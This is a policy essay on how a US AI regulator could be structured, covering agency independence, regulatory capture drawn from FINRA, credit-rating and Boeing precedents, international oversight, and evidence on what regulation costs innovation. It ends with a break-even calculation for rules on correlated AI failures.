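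The right to a jury also limits how a regulator can impose fines. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Court held that people the SEC accuses of fraud have this right when the agency seeks civil penalties, so it cannot impose them through its in-house judges. The FRONTIER Act largely avoids this problem because the attorney general would sue for penalties in court. But a case against three companies over one payment failure could take years. More challenges are likely, since Justice Gorsuch used the *Slaughter* case to urge the Court to enforce the right to a jury and the limits on delegating power to agencies.

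The third limit concerns private regulators. Courts generally let a private body assist an agency as long as the agency keeps the final say. In 2025, the Supreme Court upheld a telephone subsidy fund that a private company helps to run, partly because the company only advises the government on how much money to raise. In 2024, a federal appeals court ruled that FINRA, the stockbrokers' self-regulatory organisation, could not expel a firm before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. An AI body modelled on FINRA might therefore have to wait for the SEC before taking a dangerous model off the market. The FRONTIER Act's verifiers face less legal risk because only the Secretary can issue an order.

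### What independence can Congress still provide?

Congress can give a regulator its own income, so that it does not depend on a yearly vote. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, for example, is funded by the Federal Reserve, an arrangement that the Supreme Court upheld in 2024. Separate funding protects an agency from Congress much better than from a director who wants it to do less. In February 2025, the bureau's acting director told the Federal Reserve that he would not take the next payment.

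Fixed terms offer even less protection after *Slaughter*. They still spread out vacancies, and Senate confirmation makes replacing someone slower, but neither prevents a dismissal.

Duties to publish are more promising, because they make political interference visible. The FRONTIER Act would require the Secretary to send every emergency order to Congress within three days and to publish final orders, with some redactions. But the Secretary would not have to explain a decision to do nothing after a verifier's warning. Congress could require a written answer within a week.

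An expert board can investigate and advise without executive power, but it needs a statute to protect it. The Cyber Safety Review Board, created by presidential order, investigated a major breach at Microsoft. A departmental memo dissolved it in January 2025 while it was investigating the hacking of telephone companies. *Congress moves at tech pace* contrasts this with the National Transportation Safety Board, which has lasted about sixty years because Congress wrote it into law. That statute protects the board more than its members, one of whom President Trump dismissed in 2025.

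As another safeguard, the FRONTIER Act would let state attorneys general, whom the president cannot dismiss, choose to receive incident reports and sue developers for penalties. This protection is incomplete because a state's case would have to stop while the federal attorney general pursued the same violation.

### Independence in the EU and the UK

The EU's AI Office is part of the European Commission, so it is not independent of the Commission's political leaders, though no national government can dismiss a commissioner. The Commission can fine a developer or order it to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fines. A panel of independent scientists can send the AI Office a formal alert about a dangerous model, which makes a warning harder to ignore.

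In Britain, Parliament can protect a regulator's leaders by ordinary statute, and no court can strike that protection down. It has not done so for the AI Security Institute (AISI), which is part of a government department and has no statute of its own. Ministers can put pressure even on regulators that have their own statutes. The chair of the competition authority left in January 2025 after ministers decided the authority was not doing enough for economic growth.

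### Staff, pay and access to models

A regulator's powers are of little use without staff who can interpret the evidence. The EU's evaluation unit began enforcement with 36 staff, or one and a half for each signatory of the Code of Practice, before counting anyone needed to study how the companies' systems interact. AISI is larger, and in 2025 it reported an annual budget of £66 million and more than 100 technical staff. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), started with much less: Congress set aside up to $10 million for its predecessor in 2024. The June 2026 draft of what became the FRONTIER Act included ten times that amount per year.

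Governments also struggle to match the pay at AI labs. AISI has advertised senior technical posts at up to £145,000 a year, and the ordinary US federal pay scale stops just below $200,000. Leading labs can pay experienced researchers several times as much. Congress has exempted the SEC and other financial regulators from the ordinary scale and could do the same for an AI regulator, which would narrow the gap but not close it.

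A regulator's access to models depends heavily on the country. Unlike the Commission, British and American testers rely mainly on agreements with the labs. The 30-day window for government access before release, set up in June 2026, is voluntary, according to Spencer Fane. Even full access to every frontier model would leave a large gap in what a regulator can learn about network risks, because the records of what agents send each other belong mostly to the businesses that use the agents.

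### Powers beyond the border

AI agents trade across borders, but a regulator usually cannot inspect a company or seize its records abroad. An emergency order can still have effects far outside the country that issues it. In June, an American order cut off Anthropic's customers around the world from two models for more than two weeks. Under the FRONTIER Act, only the developer could demand a hearing, so a Canadian hospital whose AI purchasing agent stopped working because of an order could not. The bill also does not require the Commerce Department to warn Canada's government.

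Market-access conditions are the strongest tool a government has over foreign companies. The EU AI Act applies to any developer that sells in the EU, wherever it is based, and a developer that refuses to comply can lose about 450 million potential users. A small country has much less leverage because a lab may leave its market. Market-access conditions also work better on sellers than on buyers. If the Canadian hospital group only orders from a German wholesaler, it has no product for the EU to ban.

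Under mutual recognition, each country accepts the other's tests, so a developer does not have to repeat them. Aviation regulators have long done this, but the arrangement relies on trust. After two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, Europe's regulator did its own review before it let the model fly again.

To deal with network failures, regulators need shared records more than shared certificates. Securities regulators have had an agreement to share records since 2002, and more than 120 of them can now ask each other for trading and bank records during an investigation. A similar agreement on AI agents would let a German official obtain the hospital group's logs through a Canadian regulator, but only if Canadian law allowed that regulator to demand them.

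The Council of Europe's convention on AI is a binding treaty that opened for signature in September 2024, and its signatories include the EU, Britain and the United States. Countries that ratify it must manage the risks that AI poses to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and must exchange relevant information. But they can choose how to apply it to private companies, and it has no inspectors or fines. A payment failure that caused only financial losses would fit poorly within its scope.

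Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a further agreement, the "Manchester Compact", on 30 November 2026, and Britain will pursue it while chairing the G20 in 2027. The compact would cover human oversight, independent checks, beneficial uses of AI and the disclosure of risks and incidents. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill, so Britain may negotiate rules on disclosure before its own officials can compel an AI lab to disclose anything.

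## Would the companies capture the regulator?

AI companies would almost certainly influence any regulator that oversaw them. A regulator that leans somewhat towards the industry may still prevent a good deal of harm, so this influence alone would not make regulation a mistake. But the companies might shape the rules to suit themselves so much that the public would be better off with no rules.

### Stigler's theory and a stricter test

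In 1971, the economist George Stigler challenged the idea that governments regulate mainly to serve the public. He argued that industries usually acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that his paper never used the phrase "regulatory capture", although people now associate the phrase with it.

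A state can do things that no company can, such as forbidding a rival to open for business. Suppose a licensing rule keeps out new competitors, which lets five equally large companies charge their 100 million customers an extra $10 a year. Each company gains $200 million a year and can justify spending heavily on lobbying. Each customer loses only $10 a year, so hardly any will organise against the rule.

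Stigler's examples included the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not let in any new major airline since 1938. But Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978 over the objections of most large airlines, so industries do not always get the regulation they want. A ProMarket essay marking the fiftieth anniversary of Stigler's paper lists overclaiming as the paper's first weakness. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarises the milder view of Stigler's fellow economist Sam Peltzman. Rules that improve safety on balance, such as requirements for drug trials, can still favour large firms, which bear the costs more easily.

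*Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2013) sets a higher standard of proof. It defines capture, as quoted in Wallach's review of the book, as regulation being "consistently or repeatedly" directed away from the public interest and towards the industry's, through the industry's intent and action. A critic therefore has to say what the public interest requires, show a pattern of departures from it, and show that the industry caused them, and a company's support for a rule proves none of these things.

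In ProMarket, Carpenter suggests measuring the public interest by what a statute was meant to achieve. Suppose a law requires companies to report near misses involving AI agents, and the regulator, under pressure from the companies, keeps narrowing the definition of a near miss until almost no company reports anything. That would probably count as capture. The method works less well if the companies also shaped the statute.

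Moss and Carpenter distinguish weak capture, which makes regulation less useful than it could be, from strong capture, which makes it harmful on balance. They suspect that strong capture is far less common.

### Lobbying over the statute

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, is the most detailed study of influence on American AI policy. They held 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024 and asked which channels of influence mattered most. None of the experts they approached worked for a developer of general-purpose AI at the time.

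| Channel | What it involves | Interviews that named it, out of 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering which problems and solutions officials consider | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying, private meetings and events | 13 |
| Academic capture | Shaping research through funding or computing power | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding information or choosing favourable examples | 9 |
| Status | Officials deferring to technical or social prestige | 7 |
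| Media capture | Influencing news coverage | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Political donations, favours and invitations | 4 |

The sample was small and not random, and these opinions about influence don't measure its effects. Lobbying records partly support them. Wei and colleagues cite a count in which industry had hired 85% of the Washington lobbyists working on AI in 2023. That year, 77% of senior European Commission members' registered meetings on AI were with industry.

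Most of the experts did not think companies had captured American AI policy. They worried more about weak rules, or none, than about rules that protect large companies from competition. Such protective rules came up in only three interviews. One expert thought regulatory barriers hardly mattered when training a model could cost a billion dollars.

The tactic they described that is most relevant to network risks is moving duties from the companies that develop general-purpose models to the companies that use them. In the payment failure, however, only the lab could easily have corrected its agent.

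In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of influence in 100 news articles about four events between 2023 and 2025: the final negotiations over the EU AI Act and three international AI summits. They found 249 cases that fitted their 27 patterns of capture. Claims that regulation stifles innovation were among the most common. The study shows how varied the tactics are, but it can't show how often they succeed, because journalists report lobbying selectively and arguing against a rule is not capture as Carpenter and Moss define it.

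### The warning about a regulatory "moat"

By 2026, the leading labs were asking for regulation, which made some officials suspicious. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said AI firms were trying to frighten Americans into demanding a regulatory "moat" that would keep smaller competitors from catching up (Walker, 2026, *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*). In an earlier speech, he said he feared that hasty AI rules would further entrench the largest technology companies (FTC, 2025).

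Ferguson made his sharpest comments after Anthropic's Dario Amodei asked for an antitrust exemption so that labs could agree to slow down. Ferguson said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption together, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, however, saw no need for an exemption to discuss safety.

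Aidan Gomez, co-founder of Cohere, a smaller Canadian AI company, described Amodei's plan as the latest attempt by Silicon Valley's established firms to shape the rules. The Townhall opinion column *What’s Really Behind the Call to Regulate AI* (2026) argues that large companies can absorb fixed compliance costs that "three guys in a garage" cannot. Axios expects start-ups and open-source developers, who publish their models for anyone to use, to find certification much harder than the labs do.

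There is little sign yet of barriers shielding the largest labs from competition. In August, Ferguson himself called competition between developers of language models "pretty ferocious", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026). The FRONTIER Act also places its heaviest duties on the largest labs, so it seems poorly suited to protecting them.

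The warning applies more strongly to rules on network risks, because these rules would have to cover smaller companies, such as the maker of the fraud agent. A duty to report how many businesses depend on a model would also favour labs over open-source developers, who may not know who runs their models. Placing the duty on the companies that host the models would avoid this.

### Dependence on the companies' information

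Regulators can favour an industry without being corrupt. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that officials who know much less than the companies they regulate find it hard not to defer to them. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that AI regulators are especially prone to capture because the technology changes quickly, companies know more than officials, and a few companies control most of the resources.

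The inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in depended on OpenAI, which supplied the transcripts and set the limits. A regulator that relied on a lab's cooperation would be in a similar position. If the regulator wanted to know how the lab's payment agent reacted to other companies' agents, the lab could choose which tests to run and which results to show.

In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) tested whether companies use an information advantage when they write to American regulators. They collected 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI, then used language models to find and help classify the sources each comment cited. For comments of equal length, universities, governments, civil society groups and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did. Universities cited research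 articles at about eight times the rate of businesses.

These results count against the idea that companies overwhelm officials with technical evidence, at least in public comments. However, trade associations, which often represent the same businesses, cited legal sources at more than three times the businesses' rate. Citation counts are also a weak measure of influence. Tran and colleagues cite a study of 854 federal rules in which about two-thirds of the agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Companies can also make their case in private meetings, which leave no comparable record.

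Other groups could try to steer an AI regulator too. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* mentions lawyers, health care, education and finance, whose business AI may threaten. For example, a bank might support strict rules on payment agents because the agents make it easier for customers to use a competitor.

### Staff who move between the two sides

The "revolving door" is the movement of staff between government and the companies it regulates. Wei and colleagues report that Cédric O, a former senior French official, co-founded the AI company Mistral and then lobbied for an exemption from the EU AI Act that would have covered Mistral. They also report that Microsoft hired the top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, and later became the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first AI forum. This suggests that the hire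 gave Microsoft better access, but the company's size might also explain the second representative.

Research on other industries gives mixed results. Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia found in 2016 that credit analysts gave inflated ratings to companies that later hired them. But deHaan and colleagues found in 2015 that SEC lawyers who later left for private law firms had generally been tougher in enforcement, perhaps because toughness showed employers their skill.

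A government can also overreact to the risk of capture. Kahn (2026) reports in *A FINRA for AI?* that the Trump administration replaced its first choice to lead the Center for AI Standards and Innovation because he had once worked for Anthropic. His successor resigned after about three months. If officials exclude everyone who has worked at a leading lab, they lose many of the people who can tell whether a lab's tests are any good.

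### Regulators and assessors paid by the industry

Kahn describes several complaints about FINRA, Demis Hassabis's model for an AI body. Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, said some large brokerages found it cheaper to pay an occasional multimillion-dollar fine than to comply properly. FINRA also gained the power to label high-risk firms "restricted", but used it on no firms in the first year. The consultancy SLCG identified at least 13 that it thought deserved the label. SLCG advises law firms involved in securities disputes, so its list is useful evidence but not neutral.

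A larger study by Egan, Matvos and Seru, published in 2019, used FINRA's records on American financial advisers. About 7% of the advisers had a record of misconduct, and they were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. Many who lost their jobs after misconduct soon found another in the industry. This suggests that FINRA's discipline leaves many risky advisers in business, but it does not prove that a taxpayer-funded agency would have done better. The researchers could do the study only because FINRA publishes the records.

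The Council on Foreign Relations article calls credit-rating agencies the closest comparison for AI companies that pay their own evaluators. The company that issues a bond usually pays the agency that rates it. In 2006, Moody's gave its top rating to about 30 mortgage-related securities every working day, and 83% of the mortgage securities given that rating that year were later downgraded. The housing crash also surprised many people who had no conflict of interest, so the failed ratings alone do not prove that the fees were to blame.

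Better evidence comes from 1974, when Standard & Poor's stopped charging investors for its bond ratings and began charging issuers, as Moody's already did. Jiang, Stanford and Xie found in 2012 that S&P had rated the same bonds lower than Moody's did before the change. Afterward, S&P's ratings rose and the difference disappeared.

Verifiers under the FRONTIER Act would face similar, possibly stronger, pressure. Only about five developers would have to hire one, so a verifier with two clients of equal size would lose half its income if it offended one. The bill's main safeguard against this is the threat of losing its licence. Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* reports that labs could also end up paying evaluators' salaries under Anthropic's draft bill.

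### Boeing's own inspectors

The FAA lets aircraft makers carry out much of the certification of their own planes. At Boeing, about 1,500 employees did this work, and a few dozen FAA staff oversaw them. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of the employees who answered reported undue pressure.

Boeing's 737 MAX had new software that could push the plane's nose down. During development, Boeing raised the limit on how far the software could move part of the tail, from 0.6 degrees to 2.5. Some FAA flight-test staff knew about the change, but key FAA certification engineers later said they did not. The software contributed to two crashes in 2018 and 2019 that killed 346 people. A congressional investigation found cases in which FAA managers overruled their own experts at Boeing's request.

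That finding is closer to capture than delegation is. Regulators had delegated work for decades while flying became much safer. In 2020, Congress gave the FAA more control over the Boeing employees who work on its behalf and required manufacturers to disclose more about safety-critical systems.

The White House accord relies on similar insiders, because each company's own team checks its safety controls first. The 737 MAX also shows why a regulator needs to hear about changes made after its first review. A lab could get a payment agent approved and then let it resend payments more aggressively. The lab might consider the change minor, even if it was enough to start a backlog across a payment system.

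### Which safeguards are likely to work?

**Separate funding** has the best experimental support. In Gujarat, India, industrial plants used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan ran a two-year experiment in which some plants were instead randomly assigned an auditor, who received a fixed fee from a central fund and faced random checks. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show how much of the improvement came from the funding.

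Congress could apply the same idea by charging large AI developers a fee and letting officials assign the verifiers. The Council on Foreign Relations article would go further by keeping industry money out of the safety standards altogether. It suggests the engineering consortium MLCommons for the shared testing tools, which labs would fund, and institutions such as RAND and the Center for Democracy & Technology for the evaluations. Finding enough independent funding would be difficult, because Congress can cut a budget and a wealthy donor may own shares in AI companies.

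**Guaranteed access** to models would stop a lab from shutting out an evaluator that criticizes it. Labs now grant access at their own discretion, one release at a time and under confidentiality agreements. The article proposes multiyear agreements that tie a lab's funding to access, including to models it uses only internally. A statute would be safer, because a lab could break an agreement and accept the bad publicity. Neither would give evaluators access to the records of other companies' agents.

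**Public-interest seats** on the board are a weaker protection. FINRA already requires its public governors to outnumber industry representatives, and critics still accuse it of leniency. The article warns of "composition drift", in which public members acquire conflicts of interest. On a board with six public and five industry members, one conflicted public member could swing a vote. The article also proposes seats for allied governments and public-interest groups. For network risks, hospitals and payment companies should have seats too, because they suffer when agents fail together.

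Limits on moves from the regulator to AI labs need care because specialists are scarce. A two-year ban on joining a lab would remove some of the temptation to favour a future employer, but it could also discourage good candidates from taking government jobs. The article favours stable careers and scholarships in return for public service, alongside conflict-of-interest rules. Paying former officials during a shorter ban might be a reasonable compromise.

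Published decisions make favouritism easier to detect, as the research on FINRA's records shows. But most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed doubted that transparency alone would curb industry influence. Publishing some findings would also help attackers. The Council on Foreign Relations article suggests public ratings, with confidential findings for the lab and classified details for cleared officials. A regulator could still publish a reassuring rating and keep unfavourable evidence secret, so a court or a congressional committee would need access to the full file.

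### Would companies have less influence without regulation?

Without binding rules, the companies largely write their own. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the White House accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, although President Trump called it "morally binding". Companies that want to avoid regulation can defend this arrangement by warning about capture, a tactic that *Reverse Regulatory Capture* describes.

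This is a good reply to anyone who treats inaction as neutral. It holds if capture is weak, because even an imperfect duty to report near misses would give officials information they now lack.

The reply fails if the new rules replace something better. Courts, state governments and financial supervisors already constrain AI companies to some extent. A captured federal regulator could do harm if its approval protected companies from lawsuits, or if its statute blocked stronger state laws without replacing them with adequate duties.

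It also fails if the rules leave the public dependent on fewer companies. In the earlier example of 1,000 firms that share ten independent AI providers, the monthly chance that at least half the firms fail together was 2.4 in 100 million. Suppose a licensing rule halves each provider's chance of failure, from 1% to 0.5%, but leaves only two of the ten in business. On average, half as many firms would fail each month, so a regulator that counted only individual failures would record a success. But the chance that at least half the firms fail together would rise to about 1%. That is roughly ten times the chance with the original ten providers even if they had shared the hidden flaw described earlier, which raised their figure to about 0.1%.

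## How much innovation would regulation cost?

Even a regulator that resisted industry influence would burden companies and their customers, and the money spent on compliance may be the smallest burden. Suppose a law required companies to test payment agents against other companies' agents before release. The maker of the fraud agent would have to pay engineers to run the tests, and its customers would get each new version later. A start-up might move abroad, or it might decide that a similar product was no longer worth building, which would leave customers with fewer suppliers.

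Delay can cost more than compliance. If an AI lab releases three models a year, and each is worth $1 billion a month more to users than the one before, a 30-day review of each release costs users about $3 billion a year. The reviews might cost a few million dollars. The loss from products that nobody builds is the hardest to measure, but economists have tried to estimate it in other fields.

### Apps after the EU's data protection law

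The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which restricts how companies use personal data, took effect in May 2018. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps on Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of available apps disappeared around the time the law took effect, and launches of new apps fell by 47%.

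The apps that disappeared mattered little because few people used them, but the drop in new launches was more serious. Use of newly launched apps, relative to the number of Android users, fell by 45%, almost as much as the number of launches. Developers apparently cannot predict which apps will succeed, so a cost that deters half of all launches also deters nearly half of the successes. The researchers estimated that users would eventually lose 32% of the value they get from apps, not counting any benefit from better privacy.

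Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) objected that Google was removing old and low-quality apps during the same period. More than a month before the law took effect, the Play Store lost over 116,000 apps in a single day. Apple's store lost only about a tenth of its apps after the law took effect, continuing an earlier decline.

This objection is strong against the figure for disappearing apps but weaker against the fall in launches, because Janßen and colleagues found that launches also fell by about half on Apple's store. But they had no unaffected region for comparison. Developers in countries such as India and Japan withdrew apps at about the same rate as developers in the EU, which could mean that the law had worldwide effects or that something else caused the withdrawals.

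The study is a poor guide to frontier labs, which are few and spend enormous sums on each model. It is more relevant to the small companies that build agents on those models, because their products are cheap to develop and hard to judge in advance. Clear guidance might reduce the burden on them. In a survey of 650 German app developers, 36% said they did not know enough about the law's details, and one in 11 had decided not to launch an app they had already developed.

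The GDPR also seems to have helped large suppliers, at least for a while. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg found that websites temporarily used about 15% fewer outside technology suppliers, and that the supplier market became about 17% more concentrated. A similar effect in AI could make correlated failures more likely.

### French firms with just under 50 employees

French companies take on extra legal duties when they reach 50 employees, including setting up a works council and a health and safety committee. *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, 2023) reports that the share of firms that innovate, as measured by patents, drops sharply just below this threshold. Firms usually innovate more when demand grows in their export markets, but those with just under 50 employees responded much less.

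Aghion and colleagues estimate that the extra duties act like a 2.6% tax on profits and reduce innovation across the French economy by 5.7%, which would lower annual growth from about 1.7% to 1.6%. The whole effect was on incremental patents. Firms pursued major inventions as often as before, perhaps because a large gain makes crossing the threshold worthwhile.

The comparison of firms on either side of the threshold is convincing, but the figure for the whole economy depends on the economists' model. Labour law also differs from safety regulation because its costs rise with the number of staff, regardless of the product's risk.

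An AI company might similarly stay small to avoid a duty. A lab is unlikely to give up billions in revenue to avoid hiring a verifier under the FRONTIER Act. But a medium-sized agent maker with 9,900 business customers might stop adding more if a network rule began at 10,000. Legislators could reduce this effect by phasing in duties as a company grows.

### New drugs after 1962

In 1962, Congress required drug companies to prove that new drugs were effective as well as safe before selling them. Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, found that the number of drugs with new active ingredients fell from an average of 41.5 a year before the law to 16.1 afterwards. Using data from 1948 to 1962, he predicted that companies would have introduced about 41 a year without the law. He attributed the whole shortfall to the law, and estimated that the net cost to consumers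 was equivalent to a 5–10% tax on drugs. This estimate subtracts the money consumers no longer wasted on ineffective drugs, but doesn't account for any gain in safety.

Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, pointed out that Peltzman's method attributes the effects of anything else that changed after 1962 to the law. They used Britain as a comparison because it did not require formal proof of effectiveness until 1971. Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States, but it also fell nearly threefold in Britain. They concluded that the law had multiplied the cost of each new drug by 1.8 to 2.3, which explained more than a third of the total increase.

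*Lost medicines* (2018) also describes an industry that had begun to shrink before the law. Peltzman therefore probably overstated the law's effect, but even the more cautious estimate is large.

This is the best evidence on how much innovation might be lost if AI models needed approval before release. Dario Amodei's proposed agency could require such approval, and Arbel and colleagues' licences would. The evidence is much less relevant to incident reports or agent identifiers, which do not keep a product off the market. Drug approval also takes far longer than the 30 days that Demis Hassabis suggests for testing AI models. But AI models go out of date faster than drugs, and for a lab that releases three models a year, 30 days is a quarter of the time between releases.

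Delay does the most harm when people urgently need a product. *Peltzman Revisited* finds that faster approval of vaccines in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits. An AI regulator with the power to block releases would need a similar way to approve urgent ones quickly, such as a model that fixes a dangerous software flaw.

### Estimates for AI laws

In 2021, the European Commission estimated that its proposed AI Act would add €6,000 to €7,000 to the cost of an average high-risk system worth about €170,000. Verifying compliance could add another €3,000 to €7,500. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, put the total cost to the European economy at €31 billion over five years. Researchers who worked on the Commission's supporting study replied that the think tank had misused their highest figure, a 17% overhead that applied only to high-risk systems from companies that were not already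 doing any of the required work.

Both estimates came before legislators added rules for general-purpose models, so neither shows what the Act costs frontier labs. They also focus on compliance costs, which may be a small part of the total.

The EU postponed its main rules for high-risk AI by 16 months mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready, but the Commission also wanted to make European companies more competitive. The Commission expected its wider package of digital reforms to save up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. That figure also covers changes to data and cybersecurity rules, so it is not an estimate of what the AI Act costs. The postponement suggests that a duty is more expensive when companies have to comply before anyone has explained how. The delay also left companies that had prepared on time with costs their competitors could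 put off.

California's SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, which is too short for a study like those of apps and drugs. Investors are still funding the labs it covers. A funding round in September 2025, the month the governor signed the law, valued Anthropic at $183 billion. By June 2026, a newer round had valued it at $965 billion, according to *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026). The law could still have reduced innovation modestly, and a boom this large would hide the effect.

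Regulation also costs companies more when rules differ from place to place. Wasi, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that inconsistent national rules make companies repeat assessments, and that small companies suffer most. If five places each required a $200,000 assessment, the total would be 10% of annual revenue for a company that earns $10 million, but only 0.01% for one that earns $10 billion. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors argue similarly for a single national standard in Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026).

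### Competition with China

President Trump has rejected calls for new AI regulation and prioritized keeping the United States ahead of China, according to The Straits Times' *US AI task force, led by Jay Clayton, to report*. This argument against regulation is strongest if the American lead is small. In July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, which Eastland and Cook describe as a rival to more expensive systems from OpenAI and Anthropic. If AI also speeds up AI research, a country that falls behind may never catch up.

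American rules would not slow China's labs. If those labs took the lead, customers around the world might build their agents on Chinese models, and American regulators could not easily inspect the developers. Those agents could still pass on errors and fail together. The United States would then have lost an economic and military advantage without reducing the risk.

*The China Clause* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) reports that Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that tighter Western regulation could let competitors in less regulated regions innovate and expand faster. Companies list many possible risks in a prospectus, so the warning is little evidence of how likely this one is.

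The argument that regulation would let China catch up is much stronger against rules that slow research than against rules that delay the release of finished models. Suppose American labs are six months ahead and Chinese labs keep up their current pace. A 30-day review of each finished model would cut the lead in released products to five months, where it would stay. A rule that slowed American research by 10% would shrink the lead by 1.2 months every year, eliminating it in five years. Agent identifiers, incident reports and automatic pauses in payment systems should have little effect on research speed or release dates.

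Chinese companies also face regulation. Wasi and colleagues note that China requires filings and security assessments for systems that could influence public opinion. American rules could apply to foreign companies that sell in the United States. They would also cover businesses that used an open Chinese model in American payment systems or hospitals, though they would not stop people from downloading the model.

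David Sacks, who advises Trump on technology, attributed Kimi K3 to America "tying itself in knots", partly by pushing for government approval of models. But Congress had passed no law requiring approval. If the federal government had slowed American labs by then, it had done so mainly through improvised interventions.

### The June 2026 restrictions

The most disruptive intervention was the June order that led Anthropic to switch off Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Commerce Department issued it as an "is-informed letter", which tells a particular company that it needs a licence for certain exports. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this use of export controls unprecedented and says such company-specific actions have created uncertainty for the AI and cloud-computing industries.

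The letter to Anthropic gave no details of the security concern, Kahn reports. Officials had told the company that they knew of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and would probably also work on rival models that the government had not restricted. In Anthropic's view, applying the same standard to every lab would stop almost all new releases. It said that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a fair and transparent process set out in a statute.

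The government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to approved partners, according to DW. Complaints about these ad hoc measures preceded the administration's July plan for a regulator, which Eastland and Cook say would have given the labs more certainty. A lab that knows about a 30-day review in advance can plan a launch around it, which isn't possible with an unexpected letter.

The uncertainty continued after Commerce lifted the restrictions. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that similar actions could happen again and seriously harm its reputation. The order may also have weakened the American position against China. The AI critic Gary Marcus predicted that it would persuade many Chinese-born researchers at American labs to return to China.

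These events support the case for predictable rules, but they don't prove that a statute would have cost less. Anthropic's models were unavailable for less than three weeks, whereas a final order under the FRONTIER Act could last 90 days. A statute would save money only if it replaced improvised measures. If officials could still use export controls, companies might have to comply with those as well as the statute.

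### When a disaster slows innovation

A serious failure can also hold back innovation. Thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in the late 1950s and early 1960s, gave doctors and drug companies good reason to be more cautious. Grabowski and colleagues quote the economist Stanley Lebergott, who argued that companies would have tested fewer adventurous drugs even "if the entire FDA staff had gone fishing". In Britain, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell, which is consistent with Lebergott's argument but could have had other causes.

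The thalidomide disaster also helped bring about the 1962 law, and Peltzman doubts that Congress would have passed it otherwise. But American regulators had already kept thalidomide off the market under the old rules, and the new law's main aim was to stop people from wasting money on drugs that did not work. Legislators who act after a disaster may therefore pass burdensome rules that do little to address its cause. This is a reason to adopt modest rules on network risks before a disaster happens.

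A failure can hurt one company without slowing its whole industry. In October 2023, a driverless taxi run by Cruise dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco after another car had hit her. California suspended Cruise's permits, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi business in December 2024. Cruise's competitor Waymo kept expanding. After a network failure, though, customers might find it harder to tell which products were safe, so the damage could spread to more companies.

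### A break-even calculation

Suppose a rule costs $2 billion a year, including delays and products that companies never build. It might prevent a network failure that would cost $1 trillion, or roughly 3% of annual American output. The rule pays for itself if it lowers the yearly chance of that failure by at least

$2 billion ÷ $1 trillion = 0.2 percentage points

A reduction from 1% to 0.8% would be just enough. The required reduction is proportional to the cost and inversely proportional to the loss.

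| Yearly cost of the rule | Reduction needed for a $1 trillion loss | Reduction needed for a $10 trillion loss |
|---|---|---|
| $2 billion | 0.2 percentage points | 0.02 percentage points |
| $20 billion | 2 percentage points | 0.2 percentage points |

The starting risk matters as much as the cost. If the yearly chance of a $1 trillion failure is 1%, the $2 billion rule has to prevent one in five such failures to pay for itself. If the chance is 0.1%, the rule would cost more than it saves from these failures even if it prevented all of them. The same is true of a $20 billion rule at either level of risk.

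Nobody can calculate the starting risk of a $1 trillion AI failure from past cases, because none has happened. Waiting for evidence would not help either, because distinguishing a 1% yearly chance from a 0.8% chance by the usual statistical standards would take about 35,000 years of data with the rule and another 35,000 without it.

Researchers could instead estimate how often dangerous errors start, how likely they are to spread and what share the rule would stop, then multiply the three estimates. But if each estimate could be three times too high or too low, the result could be wrong by a factor of 27, and supporters and opponents of the rule could both find a plausible number that suited them.

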